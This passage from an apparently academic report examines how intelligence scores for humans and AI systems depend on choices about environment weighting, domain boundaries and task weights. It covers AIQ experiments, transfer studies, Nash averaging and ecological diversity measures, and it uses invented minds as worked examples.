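Legg and Veness tried one simple machine to see whether the resulting scores would make sense. Their test, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient or AIQ, estimates universal intelligence by sampling. It generates random bits until they form a complete program, runs the agent in the environment that the program describes, and averages the rewards over many programs. Each extra bit in a program halves the chance of drawing it, so the sampling supplies the weights. Every program for an environment adds to that environment's weight, whereas Legg and Hutter's original measure counts only the shortest.

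The reference machine runs BF, a programming language with eight symbols. Legg and Veness added an instruction that produces random symbols. Rewards range from −100 to +100. The first bit of each program determines whether to reverse the sign of the rewards, so an agent that acts at random scores zero. The test discards any program that takes more than 1,000 computing steps to respond to an action.

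They tested the following agents:

- Random chooses every action at random.
- Freq tracks the average reward of each action and ignores what it observes.
- Q(0), Q(λ) and HLQ(λ) are versions of Q-learning, a standard method that learns how good each action is in each situation. HLQ(λ) also adjusts its own learning rate.
- MC-AIXI is a practical approximation of AIXI that learns a model of its environment and plans by simulating possible futures.

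Most agents faced 10,000 sampled programs per test. In runs of 100,000 steps, the scores rose in the order of the list, as Legg and Veness had expected. MC-AIXI scored consistently higher when it had more simulated futures to plan with. In shorter runs every agent's score fell, and the order stayed the same except for MC-AIXI, which learned too slowly to keep its place. Legg and Veness also varied the number of symbols on the tape and swapped the positions of reward and observation, and the results were qualitatively the same.

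Vadinský (2018), in *Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems*, repeated the experiments. His results for Freq and the Q-learning agents agreed well with the originals, but his values for MC-AIXI differed. Unlike Legg and Veness, he found that changing the set of available actions had some effect. He judged the test reliable overall, though dependent on its reference machine and sensitive to its settings.

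The AIQ results are decent evidence that a simple machine chosen in good faith needn't produce absurd rankings. They are weaker evidence that different machines produce similar rankings, because every variation was a small change to the same machine. Legg and Veness count the experiment as a single data point. The agents were also fairly easy to rank. Freq and the Q-learning agents form a series of improvements, so the comparisons among them resemble A against C more than A against B. MC-AIXI works quite differently from the rest, and its rank depended on the length of the run.

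### How little hard problems count

Even if everyone agreed on a machine, the weights might still emphasize the wrong environments. In *Measuring universal intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) estimate that the sixteen or so environments with programs of four bits or fewer would have about 95% of the total weight, leaving 5% for all the others, where more interesting things might happen.

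If the weights fall off at that rate, environments above 20 bits carry only about a millionth of the total weight. An agent that earns full reward in every environment up to 20 bits and nothing in the rest would get 99.9999% of the available score. An agent that earns 90% of the full reward in every environment would get 90%. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe doubt that the first agent is more intelligent, and point out that a genius who was clumsy at simple things would score badly.

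Hibbard attributes the problem to how the measure applies Occam's razor. The razor favors short programs as explanations of data, but the measure uses programs as test questions, and longer programs make harder questions. One could argue that longer programs should therefore get more weight. But the weights can't keep increasing forever, because their total over infinitely many environments must be finite. On any reference machine, a finite number of environments therefore determines nearly all of the score.

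Legg and Hutter knew that a complex environment is not always difficult. It may need an enormous program and still give the maximum reward whatever the agent does. They weight by complexity deliberately, to reward agents for preferring simple models of the world. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe add that the complicated part of an environment may appear only after one particular sequence of actions. If the sequence consists of 20 choices between two actions, an agent acting at random finds it about once in a million attempts. Shifting weight to longer programs would therefore only sometimes make the test harder.

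The 95% figure also depends on the machine. In a sample of 200,000 BF environments, Legg and Veness found that programs of ten symbols or fewer made up almost 40%, and that a substantial share had 20 or more. By about 30 symbols, many environments looked incomprehensible to them. But their sample leaves out some of the most trivial programs, and a long program may compute an environment that a much shorter one could also produce, so the sampling method doesn't show how complex an environment really is.

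Hibbard's lower limit on size would remove the simplest environments. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe agree that this would reduce the dependence on the reference machine, but they see no clear way to choose the limit, and a test without simple environments would be of little use for weak agents. They also mention weights that fall much more slowly with program length, or that stay equal up to some threshold before falling. For each of these remedies, the test's builder must choose a new number, and that choice can affect which agents are favoured.

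The measure is also hard to use in practice because no program can compute K(μ) for every environment. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025), which studies how much intelligence a system gets from its energy, starts from Legg and Hutter's formula but calls it practically uncomputable. The paper replaces the sum over all environments with a finite list of tasks, each weighted by difficulty, so somebody still has to choose the tasks and weights.

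## Deciding where one domain ends and another begins

Anyone who builds a score from a finite list of tasks, instead of summing over every computable environment, has to sort the tasks into domains. The example of the three invented minds took calculation, language and movement as given, and their scores are no basis for grouping algebra with arithmetic or reading with speaking. Tasks could be sorted by their subject matter, their inputs and outputs, the processes a mind uses to do them, whether learning one helps with another, or what people use them for. Each of these five rules sorts most pairs of tasks sensibly but some very oddly.

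### Five ways to draw a boundary

Under a rule that treats tasks with different goals or subject matter as separate domains, chess and Go are separate domains, because a chess player tries to trap a king and a Go player tries to surround territory. Losing chess uses the same board and pieces as chess, but the rule makes it a third domain because the goal is to be the first to get rid of all your pieces. Grouping by subject matter instead puts chess with Go under board games, or with poker under games, and the rule gives no way to choose between those headings.

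Dividing domains by the format of their inputs and outputs looks more objective. It puts chess and Go together, since in both the player sees a position on a board and returns a move, but it gives odd results in arithmetic. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, gave five language models a set of closely matched tasks. Two of these were to work out 2 * 1 + 3 and to work out "two times one plus three", which belong to separate domains if we go by format. Two others were to turn "two times one plus three" into numerals without calculating anything, and to solve a word problem about how many eggs some ducks lay. These belong to the same domain, because both take words and return numerals.

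A builder might therefore separate tasks that use different mental processes. Kisako and colleagues compared tasks by finding each one's circuit, the part of the model's network that matters most for doing it. The sum in numerals and the sum in words used similar circuits, but working out an expression used a different circuit from spelling it out.

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to 46 tasks in six larger models. The researchers used pairs of nearly identical problems, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16, and estimated which artificial neurons were responsible for the change in the answer. They compared the most important 0.1% of neurons for each task. Tasks from the same domain (language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning or social reasoning) shared 12.9% of these neurons on average, and tasks from different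 domains shared 3.0%. When the researchers disrupted the neurons for one task, accuracy fell by 25.9% on other tasks in the same domain and by 2.5% on tasks outside it.

Those figures support a boundary, but they also show that tasks share a process to varying degrees, so someone has to decide how much sharing places two tasks in the same domain. The process rule also gives odd results when applied to people. *Transfer Effects of Integrated Adaptive Working Memory Training in School-Age Children* describes a model in which exact calculation relies mainly on language-related areas on the left side of the brain, while approximate calculation relies on a separate, non-verbal sense of number. Under the process rule, calculating that 19 × 21 is 399 and estimating that it is about 400 would belong to different domains.

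### Transfer as a test

Another rule is to count two tasks as separate domains if learning one doesn't help with the other. Chess and mathematics count as separate under this rule. Sala and Gobet (2017), in *Does Far Transfer Exist?*, pooled studies of whether chess lessons, music lessons and memory training improve children's cognitive and academic skills. The average effects were small to moderate, but smaller in the better-designed studies, and Sala and Gobet concluded that learning rarely transfers between distant fields.

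*Does chess instruction improve mathematical problem-solving ability?* gives the usual definitions: near transfer takes place between closely related domains, such as geometry and calculus, and far transfer between loosely related ones. If researchers decided beforehand which domains are far apart, it would be circular for a builder to use the finding that far transfer is rare to identify those domains. The builder can avoid this by measuring transfer between individual tasks first and drawing the boundaries afterwards.

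Drawing boundaries between domains can split arithmetic in two. Banerjee, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2025), in *Children’s arithmetic skills do not transfer between applied and academic mathematics*, studied children who sell goods in Indian markets. In Kolkata, researchers posing as customers bought unusual quantities from 201 of them, for example 800 grams of potatoes at 20 rupees a kilogram and 1.4 kilograms of onions at 15. At least 95% of the children got each transaction right by their second try, mostly in their heads. On a standard school test, only 32% of the same children could divide a three-digit number by a single digit.

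Skill at school arithmetic also didn't reliably carry over to market sums. In Delhi, 56% of pupils from nearby schools could do the division, compared with 15% of the working children. But when the pupils ran a pretend market stall, only 51% to 69% got the totals right, even with pen, paper and unlimited time, compared with 96% or more for the working children on real sales.

Banerjee and colleagues didn't assign children to markets or schools, and the Delhi pupils had about a year more schooling than the working children, so the two groups are only roughly comparable. The Kolkata result is stronger because the same children did well on one kind of problem and badly on the other. But the exact boundary between the two kinds of problem is hard to locate, because the Delhi pupils solved 96% of market problems when someone merely described the transaction to them.

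An even odder split comes from *Does Multi-Component Strategy Training Improve Calculation Fluency*, in which low-performing schoolchildren learned better strategies for addition but got no more fluent at subtraction. The transfer rule counts addition and subtraction as two domains of intelligence for a child who hasn't grasped that one undoes the other, though few people would list them that way.

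The boundary between an AI system's domains can depend on how engineers trained the system. Suppose a company uses the same learning program to train one network on chess and another on Go. Neither network gains anything from the other's training, so the games are separate domains. If the company instead trains one network on both games and practice at each improves play at the other, they are one domain. Han and colleagues found that a model uses some of the same neurons for two tasks, but this doesn't show that practice at one improves the other, so their results don't settle which case is typical.

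### Sorting by use

The last rule groups tasks by the job or purpose they serve. It is the most practical of the five, because the builder can look up what people ask for. *AgentHabit* (2026), which studies how AI agents behave on everyday tasks, began with categories of real requests to AI systems. A language model grouped them into 17 domains with 86 subdomains. One domain contains home energy systems, audio equipment and car mechanics. A householder might need help with all three, but together they are a strange unit of intelligence.

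The researchers also processed requests from a chat website separately from requests sent by other companies' software. This is largely why network administration and network devices ended up in different domains.

### The rules disagree

Here is how some of these pairs come out.

| Tasks | One domain if the builder goes by | Two domains if the builder goes by |
|---|---|---|
| A sum in numerals and the same sum in words | Subject matter, or process in Kisako and colleagues' models | Inputs and outputs |
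| Working out an expression and spelling it out | Subject matter | Process in the same models |
| Sums at a market stall and sums at school | Subject matter | Transfer, or use |

People who use the same rule can still disagree about where to divide domains. Han and colleagues put arithmetic and logic together under formal reasoning because the same network in the human brain supports both. *Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems* (2026) also bases its domains on brain evidence, using maps that pool the results of many imaging studies, but it separates numerical processing from reasoning. Both groupings are reasonable, and they apply the process rule at different levels of detail.

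### Boundaries that depend on the mind

Anybody can compare the inputs and outputs of two tasks without knowing who will perform them. The processes used to perform the tasks, and how much learning one helps with the other, depend on the particular mind, so domain boundaries based on them may change with the mind.

An octopus has about 500 million neurons, and *Where Is It Like to Be an Octopus?* reports that three-fifths of them are in its arms. Only about 30,000 nerve fibres connect the brain, the optic lobes and the arm nervous system. The brain selects an action, and the arms' own nervous system works out the details of the movement. Someone building a score for octopuses and dividing domains by process could reasonably treat choosing what to reach for and carrying out the reach as separate domains, though a builder who started with people might never think to separate them.

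Language models may differ from people in a similar way. Kisako and colleagues cite an experiment by Nakai and Okanoya in which the structure of an arithmetic expression influenced how people processed a sentence with a matching structure, or the reverse. This suggests that people use some of the same machinery for both. In the five models, the circuits for arithmetic structure and sentence structure were largely separate. The contrast is only suggestive, since influence between tasks and overlap between circuits are different measurements. Other human evidence is consistent with the separation found in the models, because some patients with severely impaired grammar can still do arithmetic with nested brackets.

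Han and colleagues have the best evidence that the boundaries between domains are fairly stable. When they grouped the 46 tasks only by shared neurons, the groups closely matched the four domains they took from human neuroscience. A brain saves energy by using few neurons at a time, but nothing in a language model's training rewards this, so they suggest that any system that must solve diverse problems will tend to divide the work in a similar way.

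That result counts against the idea that every mind has its own private set of domains. But all six models learned from human writing, so they are poor evidence about a mind that didn't. Han and colleagues also note that nobody has tested many of the 46 tasks on human brains, so part of the match rests on well-motivated guesses about humans. GPT-2, an older and weaker model that couldn't do the reasoning tasks, showed only the division between language and everything else, so a builder who took boundaries from it would have had two domains instead of four.

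Using human mental processes to separate domains is awkward for a score that compares different minds, because the distinctions may not correspond to anything inside a machine. *Process Matters more than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines* (2026) gives examples, from a battery of 30 short tasks, of people and AI agents performing equally well but behaving differently along the way. Boundaries based on subject matter or use are cruder, but they apply to both people and machines.

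### The argument that every taxonomy is arbitrary

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel argue that there are too many possible goals and environments for anyone to sort and weight them without being arbitrary.

Picking out the shapes and positions of objects in a cluttered room takes very complex visual processing and seems to be a form of intelligence, but it isn't clear that this ability belongs in the same construct as solving verbal puzzles. Leaving human vision out would exclude a large part of most people's thinking and much of what AI researchers have worked on. The same problem arises with grasping with five fingers, understanding speech and responding to emotional cues. Someone building a score can combine these abilities into a single construct, but could also combine them in other ways.

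Several existing lists start from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a standard classification of human mental abilities, but end up with different domains. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) keeps five domains from the theory, including one for the senses and movement. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) describes a list of ten domains for AI that leaves out six physical or sensory ones, so it does not cover grasping. The paper then reduces the ten to two components and drops vision and hearing because they fit neither.

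Chilson and Schwitzgebel's other case is about environments. People would fail at almost everything in the deep sea, inside the Earth's crust or at the centre of a star, even though they seem general. They can't detect electric fields in water or dodge softballs while hovering. It may be as unfair to blame a self-driving car for failing at a chess tournament as it would be for a dolphin to blame a person for being bad at life in the sea. A list of only the environments that suit people favours people, and anyone who tries to list environments without bias will find many different lists equally plausible.

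Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, likewise say that humans seem general only because they can't see their own blind spots. They report that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk disagree, holding that a human brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people have limited memory, time and attention, and so can handle only a tiny share of the possible problems. Both sides have a point. A person dropped into the deep sea fails at once, but people with a few years to prepare build submarines. Whether the deep sea counts as an environment where humans fail depends on how much time and equipment whoever builds the score allows.

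These cases are a good argument that no single taxonomy is correct for all minds, but some taxonomies are still better than others. A list with forty domains for board games and one for everything else is worse than any of the lists above for nearly anything a person might want to know.

### How far a purpose helps

A natural reply is that a taxonomy needs to be right only for some purpose. Chilson and Schwitzgebel allow for this when they say that generality is always relative to the goals and environments "of interest". A warehouse owner comparing robots, for example, can leave out electric fields and verbal puzzles. But the owner would treat seeing and grasping as separate domains, because a robot that can find a parcel but can't pick it up is no use, and the owner needs to know which ability is missing. The owner's purpose therefore supplies a rule that two tasks belong in separate domains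 if doing well at one and badly at the other would change the decision.

This works well for deciding what to leave out, but less well for deciding how finely to divide the rest. The owner could treat grasping as one domain, or have one domain for grasping boxes and another for grasping glassware. "Running a warehouse" doesn't determine which to choose until someone specifies what the warehouse stores.

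Practical limits also shape the list. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) started with 18 capabilities and ended with eight. Two language models rated how much each test item demanded of each capability, and the researchers dropped two capabilities because the ratings didn't agree reliably. One was attention and inhibitory control, and the other was prospective memory, which is remembering to do something later. The researchers had a sound reason to leave out what they couldn't measure, but many jobs need both capabilities.

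The reply is weakest where people most want a single score, which is for comparing the intelligence of any two minds. That purpose is too broad to exclude anything, so the original problem returns. Goldfeder and colleagues sort definitions of general AI by whether they cover any task, any important task, any task humans can do, or any important task humans can do. "Important" narrows the list only once someone has said what the tasks are important for.

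### What to write down

A score's purpose doesn't settle every choice about how to divide domains, so its builder should record how they made the rest. The record should include the rule for separating domains and, if that rule concerns processes or transfer, which minds the evidence came from.

A report that scores intelligence by domain should state how finely it divides the domains and why. *Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems* uses six domains because its brain maps cannot reliably distinguish more, and fewer would merge systems known to be separate, such as spatial navigation and early sensory processing. Given these reasons, readers who disagree know what evidence would change the list.

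Borderline tasks need an entry too, because many tasks draw on several abilities at once. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, tested seven language models on eight tasks and inferred how well each model had mastered various skills. In one analysis, only weak social reasoning could explain bad answers on a film-recommendation task. In a second, weak world knowledge could also explain them, and the models' social reasoning scores rose markedly, although their answers were the same. Jo and Wilson propose an "Evaluation Card" on which evaluators state what structure they assume the tasks have and whether the results hold up under other plausible assumptions.

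In the example of minds A, B and C, the builder might write in the entry for the calculation column that they defined the domain by subject matter because the three minds may calculate in different ways. Arithmetic and algebra count as one domain because the intended user needs both. Estimates and word problems also count as calculation, although a mind that reads badly will lose marks on the word problems. Spelling out a formula counts as language.

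## Checking what happens when domains are split or merged

Suppose a roboticist persuades the builder that walking and grasping are different domains, so that the movement column becomes two. In this invented case, each mind is exactly as good at both parts as it was at movement as a whole. With equal weights, the totals are now

A = 12 + 6 + 3 + 3 = 24

B = 4 + 6 + 10 + 10 = 30

Before the split, A led by 21 to 20. The split raised movement's nominal weight from a third to a half, although nobody had learned anything new about either mind or argued that movement matters more. Someone who preferred A could instead split calculation into arithmetic and algebra and leave movement whole, and A would then win by 33 to 24.

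A builder can check any score by splitting a domain into parts, with each mind scoring the same on every part as it did on the whole, and seeing whether any two minds change order. The builder can then do the reverse by merging domains on which each mind's scores are identical. If all domains are weighted equally, either change can reorder the minds.

### Sharing out the old weight

The obvious fix is to divide the original domain's weight among its parts. Walking and grasping then each get half of that weight, and A again leads by 21 to 20.

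This works only because it takes the original three domains as given. A second builder who started with four domains would have given walking and grasping a full weight each. If she then merged them into movement, she would give movement a weight of 2, and B would still win by 30 to 24. Both builders follow the same rule, and later splitting or merging won't change either one's ranking, so their rankings will always differ.

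A tree of domains and subdomains at least makes the initial division explicit. The builder divides the weight equally among the main branches, then each branch's share equally among its subdomains. *VOTE'N'RANK* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022) offers a two-level version for AI benchmarks, in which each test's weight is one divided by the number of tests in its group. In its toy benchmark of seven tests, the tests in the one group of three count for 1/3 each and those in the two groups of two count for 1/2 each, so every group has the same total weight.

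With a tree, splitting movement into walking and grasping no longer affects A and B, because both parts hang from the movement branch. But the ranking now depends on how the builder arranges the branches above it:

| Tree | Calculation | Language | Movement | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three separate branches | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 7 | 6.67 |
| Mental skills (calculation, language) and movement | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 6 | 7.5 |
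| Calculation and practical skills (language, movement) | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 8.25 | 6 |

All three trees contain the same domains and divide the weight equally at every fork. The second tree looks at least as natural as the first, and it puts B ahead.

### Whether bits add up

Scoring domains in bits seems to make weights unnecessary. If a mind's bits in walking and its bits in grasping always added up to its bits in movement, splitting movement into those two domains would not change the total. Yudkowsky doesn't work out whether they do, so the proof and figures below are original to this report.

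This example treats walking and grasping as independent, meaning that any walking outcome can occur with any grasping outcome and every such pair counts equally. Let *p* be the share of walking outcomes at least as good as the one the mind reached, and *q* the same share for grasping. The mind also needs a preference over pairs. The only assumption about this preference is that a pair at least as good as another in both walking and grasping is at least as good overall.

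1. The pairs that are at least as good in both parts make up a share *p* × *q* of all pairs.
2. Every one of these pairs is at least as good overall, so they are a subset of the pairs that are at least as good overall.
3. The share of pairs at least as good overall is therefore *p* × *q* or more.
4. A larger share means fewer bits, so

bits in the merged domain ≤ bits in walking + bits in grasping

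The two sides are equal only if every pair that is at least as good overall is also no worse in either part. If a gain in one part can make up for a loss in the other, the merged domain yields less than the sum.

The loss can be large. Say a mind earns 3 bits in each part, so *p* and *q* are both 1/8, and suppose it ranks pairs by the product of their two shares, with smaller products better. Its own product is *t* = 1/64. If there are many outcomes and no ties, the share for a randomly chosen outcome is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. When the first share is at most *t*, any second share will do, which contributes *t*. When the first share is some larger number *u*, the second must be at most *t*/*u*, and summing over all such *u* contributes −*t* ln *t*. So

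chance of a product at or below *t* = *t*(1 − ln *t*)

For *t* = 1/64 this is about 0.081, or one pair in twelve, which is worth 3.63 bits instead of 6.

Other joint preferences give different scores for the same performance. A mind that judges each pair by its weaker part keeps all 6 bits, while one that judges by the stronger part gets only 2.09 bits, because 15 pairs in 64 have at least one part as good as its own. All of these preferences are consistent with the preferences within each domain. Merging two domains therefore requires an exchange rate between them, which measuring in bits seemed to make unnecessary.

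It can also reverse a ranking. Take two more invented minds, D and E, and rank pairs by the product again.

| Mind | Calculation | Walking | Grasping | Total of three | Movement after merging | Total of two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 7 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 0.75 | 7.75 |
| E | 4 | 3 | 3 | 10 | 3.63 | 7.63 |

E wins if walking and grasping are separate, and D wins if they are one domain.

If the parts aren't independent, even the inequality can fail. Suppose one outcome in eight is at least as fast as the one a mind reached and one in eight is at least as accurate, but faster outcomes are usually less accurate, and only one in 1,024 is both. A mind that judges outcomes by their weaker part then scores 10 bits for the combination, though speed and accuracy score only 3 each separately. At the other extreme, if every outcome is as good for walking as for grasping and each part scores 3 bits,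 the combination also scores 3, and the sum of 6 counts one achievement twice.

### Weights based on similarity

The example of walking and grasping is extreme because each mind scored the same on both. Real tasks overlap only partly, and a builder might want two tasks to share more of their weight the more they overlap. Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, work out how to do this for AI benchmarks. The builder represents each task as a point in a space where similar tasks lie close together, and a formula turns the positions into weights that add up to 1.

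They ask which conditions a good formula should meet. In plain words:

- Every task gets some weight.
- Tasks in symmetrical positions get equal weights.
- Tasks that are nearly identical get nearly equal weights.
- Moving every task slightly changes the weights only slightly.
- Replacing a task with a tight cluster of near-copies gives the cluster about the same total weight as the task had.

The last condition is a strict form of invariance under merging. Berriaud and Wattenhofer show that it conflicts with the others, even though it seems to be what the builder needs.

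Their example uses abstract points, but tasks can stand in for them. If the two tasks are calculation and movement, which are far apart, each gets a weight of 1/2 by symmetry. If a tight cluster of three tasks (walking, grasping boxes and grasping glassware) then replaces movement, the cluster's total weight should still be about 1/2 under the strict condition. Walking's share of that weight depends on the shape of the cluster.

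| Shape of the cluster | Calculation | Walking | Grasping boxes | Grasping glassware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The grasping tasks are far closer to each other than to walking | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| All three are equally far apart | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

In the first row, the two grasping tasks are almost the same task, so together they get about as much of the cluster's weight as walking does. In the second row, the three tasks are symmetrical, so they share the weight equally. The builder can shrink either cluster until its three tasks are practically identical, and walking's weight will stay close to 1/4 in the first row and 1/6 in the second. Two nearly identical lists of tasks therefore give walking clearly different weights. In the first row, walking also gets twice the weight of each grasping task, even though it hardly differs from them.

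The two rows correspond to two trees, one with a grasping branch and one without. Strict invariance makes the weights depend on how the tree branches, even where the differences between tasks have become too small to matter.

Berriaud and Wattenhofer keep the other conditions but replace the strict one, requiring only that adding a near-copy of a task leaves the weights of distant tasks almost unchanged. Splitting movement into parts that are close together then barely affects the weights of calculation and language, but weight may shift among nearby tasks.

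They also construct a formula that meets these conditions. They place a ball of fixed radius around each task and weight the task by its share of the whole region the balls cover. Where balls overlap, their tasks split the overlap equally.

The effect on A and B is easy to calculate if the tasks lie along a line and the radius is 1. In this example, calculation and language are far from everything else, and walking and grasping are some distance apart. Calculation and language each have a weight of 1 in the totals below.

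| Distance from walking to grasping | Combined weight of walking and grasping | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 21 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 1.1 | 21.3 | 21 |
| 0.4 | 1.2 | 21.6 | 22 |
| 2 or more | 2 | 24 | 30 |

The first and last rows match the shared-weight and equal-weight totals, and the formula's totals change smoothly between them. This improves on a simpler method that Berriaud and Wattenhofer also discuss, which sorts tasks into clusters and gives each cluster equal weight. With clusters, the totals would jump from the first row to the last at the cut-off distance the builder chose.

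But A and B still swap ranks, at a distance of about 0.29. The ranking depends as much on the radius as on the distance. If the builder doubles the radius to 2, a distance of 0.4 has the effect that 0.2 had before, and A is ahead again. Berriaud and Wattenhofer allow the builder to average over many radii, but the builder then has to choose how much each radius counts.

They acknowledge the larger assumption that a suitable measure of distance between tasks is already available, and they cite research on measuring such distances, much of it on transfer between tasks. Choosing a measure raises the same problem as drawing domain boundaries, except that tasks are now judged more or less similar instead of being placed in the same domain or different ones. For example, they note that two tests in the language benchmark GLUE are notably similar, although one asks whether sentences are grammatical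 and the other whether film reviews are favourable. Anyone sorting by subject matter would probably have put them in separate domains.

The proof also covers only spaces with straight-line distance. On a flat map where distance is measured along city blocks, the same formula can give symmetrical tasks unequal weights.

### What ecologists do with similar species

Ecologists face the same difficulty when they measure a habitat's diversity, because the usual indices treat any two species as having nothing in common. Leinster and Cobbold (2012), in *Measuring diversity*, point out that such indices rate six species of barnacle as no less diverse than six dramatically different species. Their own measures use the proportion of each species and a similarity between 0 and 1 for each pair of species. The result is an effective number of species, so ten equally common and wholly different species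 have a diversity of 10.

If two species are identical, merging them leaves the diversity unchanged. Leinster and Cobbold illustrate this with a community of three unrelated species in proportions of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. A taxonomist then reclassifies the last one as two species of 0.3 each. One version of their measure, which reflects only dominance, is 1 divided by the largest proportion, with other species counted toward that proportion according to their similarity. If the two new species are treated as wholly different, the result doubles from 1.67 to 3.33. If their similarity is 0.9, it rises only to 1.75.

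Including similarity also reverses rankings in real data. Leinster and Cobbold compared butterflies of one subfamily in the canopy and understorey of an Ecuadorian rainforest. When they ignored similarity, the canopy was at least as diverse as the understorey, however much weight they gave to rare species. The understorey was more diverse for most of these weights once they set the similarity between species in the same genus to 0.5, because a single genus makes up 72% of the canopy butterflies and 41% of those in the understorey.

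A diversity measure takes the proportions as given, but the builder of a score has to find them. Leinster and Meckes (2015), in *Maximizing diversity in biology and beyond*, ask which proportions make a given list of species as diverse as possible. They consider a family of measures that differ in how much rare species count, and prove that one set of proportions maximizes every measure in the family. For a pond with one species of newt and two similar species of frog, they get 0.478 for the newt and 0.261 for each frog. These proportions lie between equal thirds, which would ignore the frogs' similarity, and 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, which would treat the frogs as one species.

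These proportions can serve as weights for domains. Suppose calculation and language have nothing in common with each other or with movement, and let *s* be the similarity between walking and grasping. Then walking and grasping each get 1/(1 + *s*) times the weight of calculation. A ranks above B exactly when *s* is more than 0.75.

No measurement establishes whether *s* is above or below that threshold. Leinster and Meckes suggest reading similarities off a taxonomic tree, and give 0.8 as an illustrative figure for two species of the same genus. Leinster and Cobbold used 0.5 for the same relationship, and said they had chosen it arbitrarily. If walking and grasping count as two species of one genus, A leads by 21.3 to 21.1 when *s* is 0.8, but B leads by 23.3 to 22 when *s* is 0.5.

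Maximizing diversity also differs from Berriaud and Wattenhofer's method by keeping strict invariance under merging. In the example of the three movement tasks, this has the drawback they identified, since walking's weight again approaches 1/4 or 1/6 depending on the shape of the cluster. Also unlike their method, maximizing diversity can give a task no weight. If word problems have a similarity of 0.5 to calculation and 0.5 to language, which have nothing in common with each other, the most diverse weighting leaves word problems out. Leinster and Meckes defend such results with the example of a forest of one oak species and ten pine species, where adding an eleventh pine species makes the forest more pine-dominated and so less diverse. They add that anyone who thinks the distinction between two species is valuable should set a lower similarity. For a score of intelligence, giving every task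 some weight seems safer, because a mind might be able to read and to calculate but fail when it has to do both at once.

Leinster and Cobbold accept that there is no canonical way to measure similarity, and reply that diversity depends on which characteristics someone cares about. A researcher interested in how parasite strains provoke the immune system should compare the genes involved in that response, not whole genomes. This is a good answer for a biologist with a specific question, but it helps less with a score meant to compare any two minds.

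### Weights from the results themselves

Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, derive the weights from the table of scores without measuring similarity. Their method, Nash averaging, treats the table as a game. One player picks a mixture of agents to maximize the average score, and the other picks a mixture of tasks to minimize it. At equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing mixtures, and the second player's mixture supplies the weights. If there are several equilibria, the method uses the one that spreads the weight most evenly.

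Exact copies then make no difference, because a second identical task gives the task-picking player no new option. Balduzzi and colleagues show the same for agents that compete directly and beat each other in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. Rock, paper and scissors each get a weight of 1/3. If someone enters a second scissors, the two scissors get 1/6 each and all the players still tie. A plain average would put rock first, because it now has two scissors to beat.

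The method produces a tie between A and B when applied to minds A, B and C. Balduzzi and colleagues first rescale each column so that the worst score is 0 and the best is 1. Language then gets no weight, because A and B both have the top score there. Calculation and movement get almost exactly half the weight each, and A and B both score 0.56. Splitting movement into walking and grasping only divides movement's half of the weight between them. If the builder leaves the scores in bits, language gets all the weight, and A and B tie at 6. C comes last in both cases.

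This treatment of A and B is defensible, since neither dominates the other, but their tie is weak evidence of how good they are, because every agent in the first player's equilibrium mixture gets the same score by construction. This also affects the paper's best-known result, a reassessment of 20 agents on 54 Atari video games. Human players tied for first place with the best programs of the time, and Balduzzi and colleagues suggested that programs had looked superhuman only because the suite contained too many games that suited them. The tie shows that the programs did not outscore people on some mixture of the games, but not that this mixture is a fairer sample of games than the original 54.

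*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) objects that the method may judge agents on just a few tasks even when there is plenty of data, as happens with A and B when language gets all the weight. It also objects that a method unaffected by copies leaves no way to mark some tasks as more important. Balduzzi and colleagues concede that Nash averaging takes control away from the user, and that the weights depend on which agents are in the table. If every mind tested were as good at walking as at grasping, the method would treat the two as copies of one task, however different they are.

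The weights can also jump. In one of Balduzzi and colleagues' examples with three players, a tiny change in the results moves the weights from 1/2, 0 and 1/2 to 1, 0 and 0. Similarly, if grasping is very slightly harder than walking for every mind, the task-picking player has no reason to use walking. This hardly affects the scores, because the two columns are nearly the same, but it means the weights don't show how much each domain matters.

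*Deviation Ratings* (2025) counts invariance to copies as a major advantage because it lets evaluators include all their data without removing duplicates. It notes that some extensions of Nash averaging to games with more players don't guarantee this invariance.

### The principle of indifference

Probability theory has a closely related problem. Under the principle of indifference, which John Maynard Keynes named in 1921, someone with no reason to favour any possibility gives them all the same probability. The probabilities then depend on how that person lists the possibilities. For a book of unknown colour, the probability of red is 1/2 if the list is "red" and "not red", but 1/3 if it is "red", "blue" and "some other colour". Splitting "not red" lowers the probability of red just as splitting movement lowers calculation's share of the weight.

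Continuous quantities cause the same trouble. Suppose a factory makes cubes with sides up to one metre long, and nothing else is known about their size. If all lengths are equally likely, half the cubes have sides of 50 centimetres or less. If all volumes are equally likely, only an eighth do. Weights based on similarity also depend on the choice of scale, because the tasks don't determine whether walking and grasping are 0.2 or 0.4 apart.

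Berriaud and Wattenhofer use the rule of maximum entropy, which developed from the principle and picks the distribution that adds the least information to what is already known. They argue that this rule requires equal weights when all tasks are equally different from one another. They conclude that using equal weights means assuming something about the tasks, which may be that they are all equally different, all alike or arranged symmetrically.

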